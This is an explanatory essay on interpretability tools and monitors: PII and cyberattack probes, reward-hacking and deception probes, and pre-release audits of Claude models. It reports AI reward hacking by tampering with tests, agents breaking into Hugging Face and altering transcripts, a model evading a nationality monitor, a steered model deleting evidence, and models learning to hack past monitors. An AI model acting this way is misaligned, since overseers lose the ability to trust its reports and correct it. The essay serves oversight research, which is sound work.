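Even people who use an explanation tool every day can misread it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists working with a dataset that contained deliberately planted common faults, then surveyed 197 more. Participants used either SHAP or a type of model simple enough to plot the effect of each input. They tended to trust the tools too much and to misuse them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The participants were trained professionals, the group that Bhatt and colleagues found reading most of the explanations.

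Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether seeing how a model works helps people notice its errors. They ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. In the basic design, the model used either two inputs or eight, and participants saw either its full formula or only its answer. The model made the same predictions in every version, so any difference in people's judgement had to come from the presentation.

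Participants who saw the formula with two inputs were better at predicting the model's prices, but they did not follow those prices more closely. Seeing the formula, rather than only the answer, also made people worse at catching and correcting large mistakes, apparently because the extra detail overloaded them. In one such mistake, the model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high.

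The formula was a completely faithful explanation because it was the model itself. But to find a fault, even with a faithful explanation, the reader has to notice the part that matters, which is harder in a language model with billions of parameters than in a formula with eight inputs.

With language models, the explanation is often just the supporting detail that the model writes next to its answer. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people factual questions and answers from a language model. Explanations made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A company would naturally see such a contradiction as a defect and try to remove it, but users lose a useful warning if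 the answer isn't corrected too.

### How a product can improve while people catch fewer errors

The usual measures of success can hide this. Suppose users ask a model 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and it answers 80% correctly. Without explanations, they accept 70% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, and choose the opposite answer for the rest. With explanations, they accept 90% of each.

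| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 800) | 560 | 720 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 200) | 60 | 20 |
| Users' correct final answers | 620 | 740 |

Users now get 120 more questions right and are probably more satisfied, so a product manager would reasonably call this a success. But the explanations raised acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, so they have not helped anyone tell the two apart. The gain came entirely from the model being right more often than not. Users now catch 10% of its errors, down from 30%.

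A safety auditor cares mostly about that last figure, because one accepted error could be the dangerous one. The auditor needs explanations that look worse when the model is worse. For an auditor who wants to know whether a model is unsafe, the value of a reassuring explanation depends on a ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(reassuring | unsafe) / P(reassuring | safe)

If a tool's explanations reassure an auditor about 95% of safe models and 95% of unsafe ones, they are worthless as evidence of safety, however clear they are. If they reassure the auditor about 95% of safe models but only 20% of unsafe ones, reassurance lowers a 10% probability that a model is unsafe to about 2%. Estimating the rate for unsafe models requires unsafe models to test the tool on, and a company that measures adoption or satisfaction has no reason to build any.

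In one example of product explainability, a practitioner interviewed by Wang and colleagues described telling a food-delivery customer that the app had suggested a tea shop because they usually ordered bubble tea at that time of day. The explanation was meant to create a "You got me!" moment. If the shop had actually ranked first because of a promotion, the customer would probably feel just as well understood, and the explanation would score just as well on any measure of satisfaction.

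### Debugging also rewards bad news

Engineers, however, have no use for reassurance when a model is failing, and they made up most of the readers in Bhatt and colleagues' study. An engineer who gets a wrong explanation changes the wrong thing, tests the model again and finds the fault still there. The cheek detector's heatmap suggested adding videos in which people raise their cheeks without smiling. If the heatmap had been wrong, the new videos would probably have made little difference, giving the engineers reason to doubt the heatmap.

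Some evidence suggests that engineers drop explanations that mislead them. One of the news engineers told Kareem and colleagues that a chatbot had led to "so many goose chases" in debugging that working without help would probably have been quicker. The engineer could tell this from the wasted hours, without a theory of faithfulness. To this extent, commercial debugging and safety research share the aim of avoiding misleading explanations, and a tool that impatient engineers have kept using for years has passed a test that many research methods have not.

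The argument is strongest when there is a known fault and a reliable way to check the repair. Safety audits often have neither. An auditor looking for deception usually starts with a model that seems to behave well, and if the tool wrongly finds nothing, no failed repair would expose the mistake. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study trusted the tools too much despite their professional experience, even though the planted faults were ordinary.

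Engineers can also repair a model without understanding what went wrong. Wang and colleagues found that when the world changes and a model's accuracy declines, practitioners often skip the diagnosis and retrain on a schedule or once they have enough new data. One practitioner retrained a recommender every week, and another retrained a detector of forged documents after finding 50 new high-quality fakes. Retraining this way takes little effort and often works, but it gives nobody a reason to check whether an explanation was faithful.

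The feedback is even weaker when faults are rare. Fraud can make up less than 0.1% of a dataset, and one fraud specialist in the same study said that the shortage of examples made both predictions and explanations unreliable. When customers complain, a bank at least learns about some of the fraud it missed.

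## Probes that filter personal data and probes that detect cheating

One way to find rare faults is to check every message or every run automatically. Probes need little enough computation to make this practical, so companies use them in products and safety researchers use them to look for misbehaviour. In 2025 Goodfire, which sells interpretability work, described a filter for personal data that it had built with the Japanese technology company Rakuten. In September 2026 it published probes that detect *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a task by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Because the two projects use much the same method, it is easier than usual to see which differences come from their purposes.

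### Building a probe

Suppose a company wants to flag messages that contain a home address. Its engineers collect examples with and without addresses and run them through a language model. For each token (a word or part of a word), they save the activations *h* at one layer, often near the middle of the network. They label the token 1 if it belongs to an address and 0 if it doesn't.

Next they fit a classifier. The usual choice is logistic regression, which turns the activations into a probability:

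*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w·h* + *b*))

Here *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, *w·h* multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and *b* is a constant. Training looks for the *w* and *b* that minimise

−Σ [ *y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*) ]

where *y* is the label and the sum runs over all examples. An example adds almost nothing to the sum if *p* is close to its label, and a lot if the classifier was confident and wrong.

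A simpler method, which needs no fitting, is the difference in means that MacDiarmid and colleagues used to detect the 2024 trigger:

*v* = (mean of *h* where *y* = 1) − (mean of *h* where *y* = 0)

A new token's score is *v·h*. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If address tokens average (3, 1) and other tokens average (1, 2), then *v* = (2, −1). The two averages score 5 and 0. A new token with activations (2.5, 1) scores 4, so it looks more like part of an address.

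The last step is to choose a threshold score above which the probe flags text. A low threshold catches more of the real cases (higher *recall*) but also flags more harmless text (higher *false positive rate*). Engineers often run the probe on ordinary text and set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of that text.

A model computes its activations anyway when it answers, so a probe that reads them adds very little computation. The usual alternative is a *judge*, a second language model that reads the text and gives a verdict. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a judge as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost of running the system.

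### Rakuten's filter

Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from customers' messages before its AI agents passed them to outside model providers. According to Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, Rakuten could not use customer data for training, so the engineers trained probes on messages generated by a language model. The probes then had to work on real messages in English and Japanese. Recall mattered most because the worst error was missing personal data, such as an address.

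Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* explains the design. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, runs alongside the main one and supplies the activations. A sparse autoencoder with 32,768 dictionary items converts them into a short list of active items, and a classifier uses that list to assign each token to one of the four types of personal data or to none. A random forest, in which many decision trees vote, was the best classifier, outperforming logistic regression. For comparison, the engineers trained probes directly on the activations.

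The SAE probes held up much better than the plain ones when the engineers moved from made-up messages to real ones. This surprised Goodfire, because plain probes had done at least as well in most earlier tests elsewhere. Even in this project, the SAE probes had no advantage on English text alone. Goodfire suggests several explanations, including the large gap between made-up and real messages and Llama's weak support for Japanese, but has not settled on one.

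The SAE probe reached an F1 score of 96%. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. The same Llama model reached only 51% when the engineers prompted it to find personal data. Llama's activations therefore contained information that prompting did not bring out. But the comparison favours the probe, because only the probe had learned from labelled examples.

DeBERTa, a smaller language model that the engineers had trained for the task on made-up messages, was a fairer comparison. It matched the SAE probe when a detection had to cover exactly the right tokens, and beat it when covering half of them was enough. Krishnan asks whether some other method would serve the same goal, and by that standard interpretability was not necessary here. Goodfire more or less concedes this, but argues that once the small model that the SAE probe reads is running, a company can add probes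 for other things at almost no cost.

Much larger models used as judges were about as accurate as the probe but far more expensive. Goodfire reports a 10-fold saving against GPT-5 Mini and a 500-fold saving against Claude Opus 4.1 in its research post, and a 15- to 500-fold saving on its customer page. Most of this saving comes from reading a small model's activations instead of paying for a large model's answers, and plain probes would save about as much. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes, which Goodfire describes as the first known use of SAEs by a business to guard a language model.

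Anyone who reads a message can see whether it contains an address, so the labels are easy to get right. Rakuten can measure how often the filter fails by checking a sample.

### Very long prompts in Gemini

Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests to its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. The aim is safety, but the probes run in a product whose users mostly want help with ordinary code. A request for help attacking a system can also look much like a request for help defending one.

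The simplest probes failed on long prompts. A linear probe usually scores every token and takes the average. Suppose an attack request of 20 tokens scores +5 per token and sits in a million tokens of harmless code that score −1. The average is −0.9999, and the request disappears. A probe could take the highest score instead, but then a single odd token is enough for a false alarm, and a prompt of that length offers a million chances for one. Kramár and colleagues got the best balance by averaging within a sliding window of ten tokens, giving more weight to tokens that matter more, and taking the highest window. Their results for four of the classifiers show the trade-off:

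| Classifier | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Attacks missed when disguised as a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 99% | 0.5% | 48% |
| Probe using the highest token scores | 0% | 44% | 4% |
| Probe using the highest ten-token window | 3% | 1% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6% | 0.7% | 21% |

The researchers had trained all three probes only on short prompts. Training on long ones also worked but cost 22 times as much.

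To set the threshold, the researchers weighted each type of error: 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless question about security. The window probe had a weighted error of 2.6% and the judge 2.0%, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Combining the two worked best. The probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% or so to the judge. This gave a slightly lower error than the judge alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, though the margins of uncertainty are wide.

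Those weights suit a product because attacks are rare and a company that kept blocking honest programmers would lose them as customers. An auditor with time to read every alarm would weigh the errors differently and choose a lower threshold. Google's work informed probes that now run in Gemini, so a safety method can work in a commercial product, but the threshold that makes it acceptable to customers also lets more attacks through.

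### Finding reward hacking

A coding agent told to make a program pass its tests can fix the program or tamper with the tests. Tampering is reward hacking, and if the grader gives it a full score during training, the model learns to do it again. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports hacking in 50 to 96% of runs across three of the most capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three common agent benchmarks.

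These rates partly reflect a broad definition. Typical cases include models that recognise an evaluation, reason about its hidden tests, or copy a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem themselves. Copying a remembered solution makes a benchmark score meaningless, but it is much less alarming than breaking into the grader.

Goodfire looked for a signal of hacking by taking the difference in means between activations on simple code examples, which were synthetic, as at Rakuten, rather than drawn from real use. The researchers then searched internet text for the passages that most strongly activated the resulting direction. One described computer makers who design processors to do well on speed tests. Another described a system for turning aerial photographs into maps that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Neither passage resembles the training examples,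 which suggests that the direction represents something like gaming a measure rather than a quirk of code. However, both passages are *about* gaming a measure, and a probe that responds to the topic could also flag a model that considers cheating and decides against it.

Goodfire says that its probes catch hacks missed by language models monitoring the chain of thought, and that the probes generalise well beyond their training data. The first claim is plausible, because a model can cheat without writing that it is cheating. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how to cheat on an evaluation, and some tried to alter their own transcripts. But showing that a monitor missed a hack requires evidence independent of both the monitor and the probe, such as an altered test file or a solution identical to a published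 one. Without such evidence, the probe's alarm may be a hidden hack or a false positive.

Researchers also disagree about which runs to label as hacking. For example, an agent might look for the answer key, find the file locked and then solve the problem honestly. *hacktrace* (2026) compares monitors trained on attempted shortcuts, which would include this run, with monitors trained on successful exploits, which would not. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) avoids the question by labelling whole models. Its classifier learns from one model fine-tuned only on hacking examples and another fine-tuned only on harmless ones, and the researchers then test it on models trained on mixtures of the two. This simplifies labelling, but the classifier might learn to recognise the fine-tuning rather than the cheating. Rakuten did not face this problem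 because an address counts as personal data whether or not anyone misuses it.

### Probes for deception

Reward hacking often leaves traces that people can check. Deception depends on what a model believes and intends, and a transcript may show neither.

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, published in 2025 by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. They told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then gave it the same statement in both cases, such as "The blue whale is the…". They left out the end of each statement so that the probe could not simply learn whether the statement was true. They then trained the probe, a logistic classifier, to predict from the activations which instruction the model had received.

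The Apollo researchers reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false positives. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the figure for the same probe fell to 73.2%.

Small changes of wording matter even more. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 such probes while varying the instructions, the statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and none of the other three accounted for more than 3%. Performance here is the chance that a deceptive answer scores higher than an honest one, so guessing gives 50%. On one set of questions that put models under pressure to lie, training with Apollo's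 original instructions gave 37%, while training with instructions about lying under pressure gave 70%.

Across ten datasets, the original instructions averaged 69% and the best single alternative averaged 72%. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset after seeing the results gave 80%, which is therefore an upper limit. Probes trained on examples from the test dataset scored above 99% on nine of the ten. Evidently, a probe can detect a type of deception very well if its builders have examples of that type. Natarajan and colleagues therefore advise organisations to decide which type they fear and build a probe for it. Rakuten did this for personal data by listing four types, but a safety researcher may be most worried about a type of deception that nobody has described yet.

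Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the labelled examples they need even to test probes for deception. They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A stick insect misleads predators without trying to. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining works, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player who bluffs is thinking about what the opponent believes. All three mislead, but only the bluff is clearly strategic, and a detector that works on the first two might miss it.

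In one of their examples, researchers rewarded another loan model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the model's summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this, or training may have given it a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely but say it would take further investigation to tell. The same doubt applies to the detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built for the model with the 2024 trigger, since that model may have been following a reflex.

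Role-play also makes it harder to label lies correctly. In one popular test, the model plays a Secret Service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied as expected, but it also wrote stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, so it was probably writing fiction. When asked who would write prompts like those in the test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it maintained this so firmly that they think it may have been sincere. If it was, labelling its claim a lie would be wrong, and a probe that correctly didn't flag the claim would be marked as having missed a lie.

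Cooney and colleagues tried to solve the labelling problem by training 13 models to have hidden beliefs that the researchers could check. Some of these models believed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. They used feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, which showed that the belief affected their behaviour outside the direct question. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, fell from 85% on models that were only told to lie to 52% on the trained models, where guessing gives 50%. A new probe, which reads the activations while the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 81% to 65%.

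The Apollo probe still ranked a lie above an honest answer about 75% of the time on the trained models, so it had kept some of its signal. Much of the drop to 52% probably came from a threshold that no longer fitted. A company could adjust the threshold once it had collected some real cases, but nobody has a collection of real models caught lying about their goals. Cooney and colleagues conclude that probes might still be useful as one tool among several in an audit, but can't support a claim such as "this model has no hidden goal" with 95% confidence.

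### How often an alarm is right

Rare targets produce mostly false alarms, as in the earlier example of one deceptive conversation in 10,000. If π is the share of cases that are real, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then the share of alarms that are right is

*rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

Take a probe with 95% recall and 1% false positives, and run it on a million cases:

| Target | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
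|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, in half of all runs | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| Personal data, in one message in ten | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| Sabotage, in one run in 100,000 | 9 or 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |

Reward hacking at the rates Goodfire found is therefore an even easier target than personal data in this respect. Outside benchmarks, misbehaviour seems to be much rarer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that coding agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of real sessions from a public dataset. At that rate, about 65% of the same probe's alarms would be correct. But the 1.9% comes from an automated judge, and if that judge also had a 1% false positive rate, about half of the cases it counted would be false alarms.

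The most serious misbehaviour may be rarer still. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its own coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level of alert, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming.

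Suppose one run in 100,000 involves sabotage and a probe detects 95% of those runs. For half of its alarms to be correct, the probe can raise only about one false alarm per 105,000 ordinary runs. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, a developer would need to test the probe on more than 300,000 ordinary runs without a single false alarm, and would also have to be sure that none of those runs contained sabotage.

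Adding further checks helps a great deal. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with activation probes, followed by a language model that reviews runs, an investigative agent, further automated investigation and finally people. If the second and third checks had the same error rates as the probe and made their mistakes independently, the second would leave 100 of the 10,000 false alarms about sabotage and the third would leave one, while all three would flag eight or nine of the ten real cases. The expensive reviewers would also read only about 1% of the runs. Independence is an optimistic assumption, though, since an innocent run that looks suspicious to a probe, perhaps because it discusses cheating, may well look suspicious to a language model too.

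### Using the same design for a new target

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) takes the type of probe that Kramár and colleagues at Google developed for requests about cyberattacks and trains it to detect reward hacking. This required new training data and a new threshold, but not a new method. Google had developed the design because it needed to check Gemini prompts of up to a million tokens with little compute, so its reuse is fairly good evidence that work on products yields tools safety researchers can use. Goodfire's move from Rakuten's filter to reward hacking is further evidence, although it doesn't show that Rakuten's project funded the later research.

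A probe's design transfers to new uses more easily than its threshold. The reward-hacking probe's threshold allows a 5% false positive rate. If half of all runs contain hacking and the probe catches 95% of them, 95% of its alarms are correct, which is good enough for many purposes during training. If sabotage occurred in one run in 100,000, a probe with the same error rates would be correct in only about one alarm in 5,000.

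The text or model that a probe monitors may also change in response to it. Rakuten's customers have no reason to disguise their own addresses, and the small model that supplies the activations stays fixed. Attackers have a reason to disguise their requests to Gemini, and Google's window probe missed 42% of the attacks that Google's researchers had disguised as stories. With reward hacking, the model itself changes as it learns.

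A monitor can keep working after further training changes the model. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Qu (2026) built a monitor on an early version of a coding model, without showing it any examples of hacking written by a model. Further training made the model hack more, and the unchanged monitor still detected it. Apparently nothing in that training rewarded the model for getting past the monitor. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that when developers penalise the runs a monitor flags, the model can learn to hack in ways the monitor misses. The monitor would then raise fewer alarms, just as it would if the model had stopped cheating, and the developer could not tell from the probe alone which had happened. By contrast, if Rakuten's filter stopped flagging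 messages, somebody could read a few of them to find out why.

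## Auditing Claude before release

Rakuten can check its filter by reading messages, but this doesn't work for the audit of a new model because nobody knows in advance whether the model has a hidden goal. However, researchers can train a goal into a model and see whether other teams find it, as Anthropic did in its 2025 "auditing game". That year, Anthropic also began examining the internals of its own models before release.

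### A planted goal

During training, a second model, called a *reward model*, often scores a language model's answers by predicting which ones people will like. Marks and colleagues, who designed the game, trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit its reward model's errors. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. The model first learned from documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but others were harmful, such as a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal that it did so.

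An investigator who notices chocolate in every recipe still has to discover the cause, which is that the model knows these preferences are errors in reward models and is exploiting them.

Earlier successes at this task depended on access to the training data. Bricken and colleagues gave the task to AI agents, which succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the fictitious documents, but failed with one trained on other text. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search for incriminating documents. That would help a developer, who has the documents, but not an outside auditor who sees only the finished model.

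Even so, the game tests tools on a model known to be unsafe, which a satisfaction survey cannot do. A tool that finds nothing wrong with the model has clearly failed. But the game covers only one goal in one model, and the training data contained documents describing that goal. The training data would probably not describe a goal that arose by accident.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

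Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an audit of the model's internals before its release in 2025, which the company believed was the first such audit of a leading language model. Nobody had planted a goal in this model or written an answer key. The model had done very well in behavioural tests. It never misbehaved in 100 artificial scenarios that tempted it to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself, while the previous model, Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11%.

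But in more than 80% of its answers, Sonnet 4.5 also wrote that the situation looked like a test. Models rarely misbehave once they have written this, so the perfect score might not carry over to real use. The scenarios were also a poor held-out test because they closely resembled ones Anthropic had used in training. That training could have taught the model to recognise such scenarios as well as to behave properly in them.

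To see what training had changed inside Sonnet 4.5, the researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and looked for dictionary items that were more active on the test scenarios in the final version than in an early one. On two of the four sets of scenarios, the item that increased most was one they had labelled "fake or suspicious content". Very little changed on ordinary documents. For the 100 scenarios, they measured only the prompts, so the increase could not reflect what the model had written about being tested.

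They also used a technique from Goodfire that exaggerates the difference between two models. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the technique computes

amplified score = new score + α (new score − old score)

If a token scores 1 in the old model and 2 in the new one, it scores 3 in the amplified model when α = 1. The amplified model pointed out tests more often than Sonnet 4.5 did, and often earlier in its answer.

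### Subtracting the awareness

These comparisons showed that the model increasingly represented the scenarios as fake, but not that this affected its behaviour. To test whether it did, the researchers steered the model away from the idea. They chose 14 directions in its activations that might represent awareness of a test. Ten were SAE items, and the other four were differences in activations between pairs of prompts, such as one describing the assistant as undergoing testing and one describing it as talking with a user. The researchers subtracted a multiple α of one direction *v* at a time from the activations *h* at every token, leaving *h* − α*v*. They adjusted α by trial and error, because subtracting too much makes the model write nonsense, and excluded garbled answers.

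| Scenarios | Answers that mentioned a test | Misbehaviour without steering | Most misbehaviour with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 varied temptations | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Subtracting any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. On the 100 varied scenarios, subtracting most directions led to misbehaviour in 0–5% of cases, and only the most effective reached 8–9%.

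Any strong disturbance might make a model behave badly, so the researchers also subtracted ten random SAE items at the same strength. These reduced mentions of tests less than the chosen directions did, and produced no misbehaviour. This control is good for the SAE directions but weaker for the four directions from pairs of prompts, because the random items did not match their varying lengths.

In one scenario, the model learned that a compliance scan was about to uncover its misconduct. Normally it refused to delete the files, and it didn't mention a test. After the "testing" direction was subtracted, it did its routine work and then deleted them. This suggests that the model's good behaviour had depended partly on an unstated awareness that it was being tested. However, the steered model deleted the files without writing any reasoning, whereas unsteered models usually write some when they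 misbehave. The subtraction may therefore have damaged its reasoning too.

### Why the correction was partial

It would be wrong to read 8–9% as the rate at which an unsuspecting Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave. The true rate could be higher, because awareness of a test probably involves many directions and the researchers subtracted one at a time. It could also be lower, because a direction might mix awareness with something else. Suppose *v* = *ae* + *bg*, where *e* represents awareness of a test and *g* represents attention to ethics. Then

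*h* − α*v* = *h* − α*ae* − α*bg*

so steering against awareness would also make the model less ethical. Anthropic considers this less likely, since the pairs of prompts do not refer to good or bad behaviour, but could not rule it out.

Sonnet 4.5's recognition of the tests only partly explains its 0% score. Even when steered, it misbehaved less than Sonnet 4 did without steering. The gap was large on research sabotage, where Sonnet 4 scored above 40%. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to steering and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4, so later training apparently improved the model's behaviour as well as its ability to spot tests. In that earlier version without steering, four of the SAE items only weakly predicted which answers would be bad.

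The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and seldom pursued aims of its own. Anthropic suspects that noticing a test reminds the model of its principles, which would be less worrying than an attempt to fool the evaluators. Either way, the tests would underestimate how often the model misbehaves.

Outside readers debated how much of the improvement was due to test awareness. In a LessWrong discussion, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card and alignment*, one commenter argues that test awareness can't be the main explanation, because the model couldn't distinguish parts of the evaluation from real use. Another objects that a scheming model would do best to misbehave very rarely, so good behaviour in those parts is not strong evidence. Steering still produced evidence that watching the model's behaviour could not, and Google DeepMind later cited the result to justify a new approach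 to its own research.

### Turning activations into text

The researchers used the steering experiment to test a suspicion they already had. But they often start an audit with only a strange transcript and a vague idea of what went wrong. An SAE can help, but someone has to work out what its dictionary items mean. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which describes activations in ordinary sentences.

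An NLA has two modules, both made from copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activations *h* inserted where one token would normally go, and writes a text *z*. The *reconstructor* sees only *z* and tries to rebuild *h* from it. Training minimises the average of

‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

where *R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's attempt. An SAE learns in much the same way, except that it has to squeeze the activations through a short list of dictionary items, whereas an NLA squeezes them through fewer than 500 tokens of text. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward the closer the reconstruction comes to *h*.

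The researchers measure progress as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activations)

If guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the reconstruction gives 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs in the study had FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

The formula doesn't require *z* to be readable. In some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving, as if the modules were using a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both modules on readable summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 had written these by imagining what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each passage, a method the researchers admit introduces unknown biases. They then tested for a private code by paraphrasing the finished explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions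 got only slightly worse, so the information seems to be in the meaning of the text.

### What the explanations showed about Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA explanations referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

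Claude seemed to have a fixed assumption that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a rigged calculator tool that returned 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how SAE features influence an answer, also found the early calculation and showed that it outweighed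 the tool's result.

Because there is no known correct explanation to compare against, the main test of an explanation is whether it agrees with other evidence. The faulty training examples are good evidence because they exist whether or not the NLA is right. The calculator case is somewhat weaker because both methods use the same model's activations and could share a mistake, although the arithmetic makes that unlikely here.

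Awareness of tests is harder to check, because nobody can observe what the model believes. The researchers changed things that ought to alter that belief. They compared evaluations with real use, steered the model towards and away from awareness, and rewrote test prompts to look more natural, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. In each case, the awareness that the NLA detected generally rose or fell as expected.

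For each transcript, they generated explanations at 50 random tokens of the model's response and counted the transcript as showing test awareness if any explanation referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts met this criterion on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. But two of 50 transcripts from real coding work (4%) also met it, so a result just above 5% is weak evidence of test awareness.

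The sampling rule can err in both directions. If one explanation in 1,000 mentions a test by mistake, the rule will wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. If real awareness appears at 1% of tokens, the rule will miss it about 60% of the time. Such misses probably occurred on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, where the NLA detected less awareness than the model had expressed in its own words. The percentages of flagged transcripts are useful for comparing evaluations but do not show how often the model believed it was being tested.

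### The planted goal again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the model from the auditing game, for which they knew the correct answer. The investigator was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it had no knowledge of the game. Agents with an NLA could find the cause without access to the training data, which agents could not reliably do with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the explanations, which described the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. Agents with an SAE found items for single preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

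When agents could search all the training data, an NLA still raised their success rate. It gave no benefit when they could search only the first stage, which contained the fictitious documents, because they found those almost at once by searching for "reward model". Agents that could search everything tended to look for the cause in the later stages, and did worse than agents limited to the first stage. An ordinary text search can therefore be as useful as interpretability for a developer with a good idea of where to look.

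Three details make the result less impressive. First, the NLA read a layer where earlier work had already located a representation of reward-model bias. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual preferences but not reward models, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. Second, the researchers changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. The change was reasonable because the old rules gave such evidence too little credit, but it favours NLAs, which supply that kind of evidence. Third, NLAs mainly helped the agents explain odd behaviours they had already noticed, and did not significantly increase the number they found.

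### Invented details

NLA explanations often contain false statements. For example, when the model reads a passage about a Korean dynasty, the explanation may name a historical source that the passage never mentions. Anyone can check that kind of claim against the passage, but auditors care about claims about what the model was thinking, which nobody can check.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* acknowledges this difficulty and explains that reconstruction is a substitute for checking accuracy directly. The substitute is imperfect because a false title from the right dynasty may rebuild the activations nearly as well as a true description, so training does little to remove it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

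They therefore recommend reading explanations for themes, and trusting a specific claim more if it recurs at several tokens. Both rules worked on claims about the text, but it is unknown whether they work equally well on claims about a model's thoughts.

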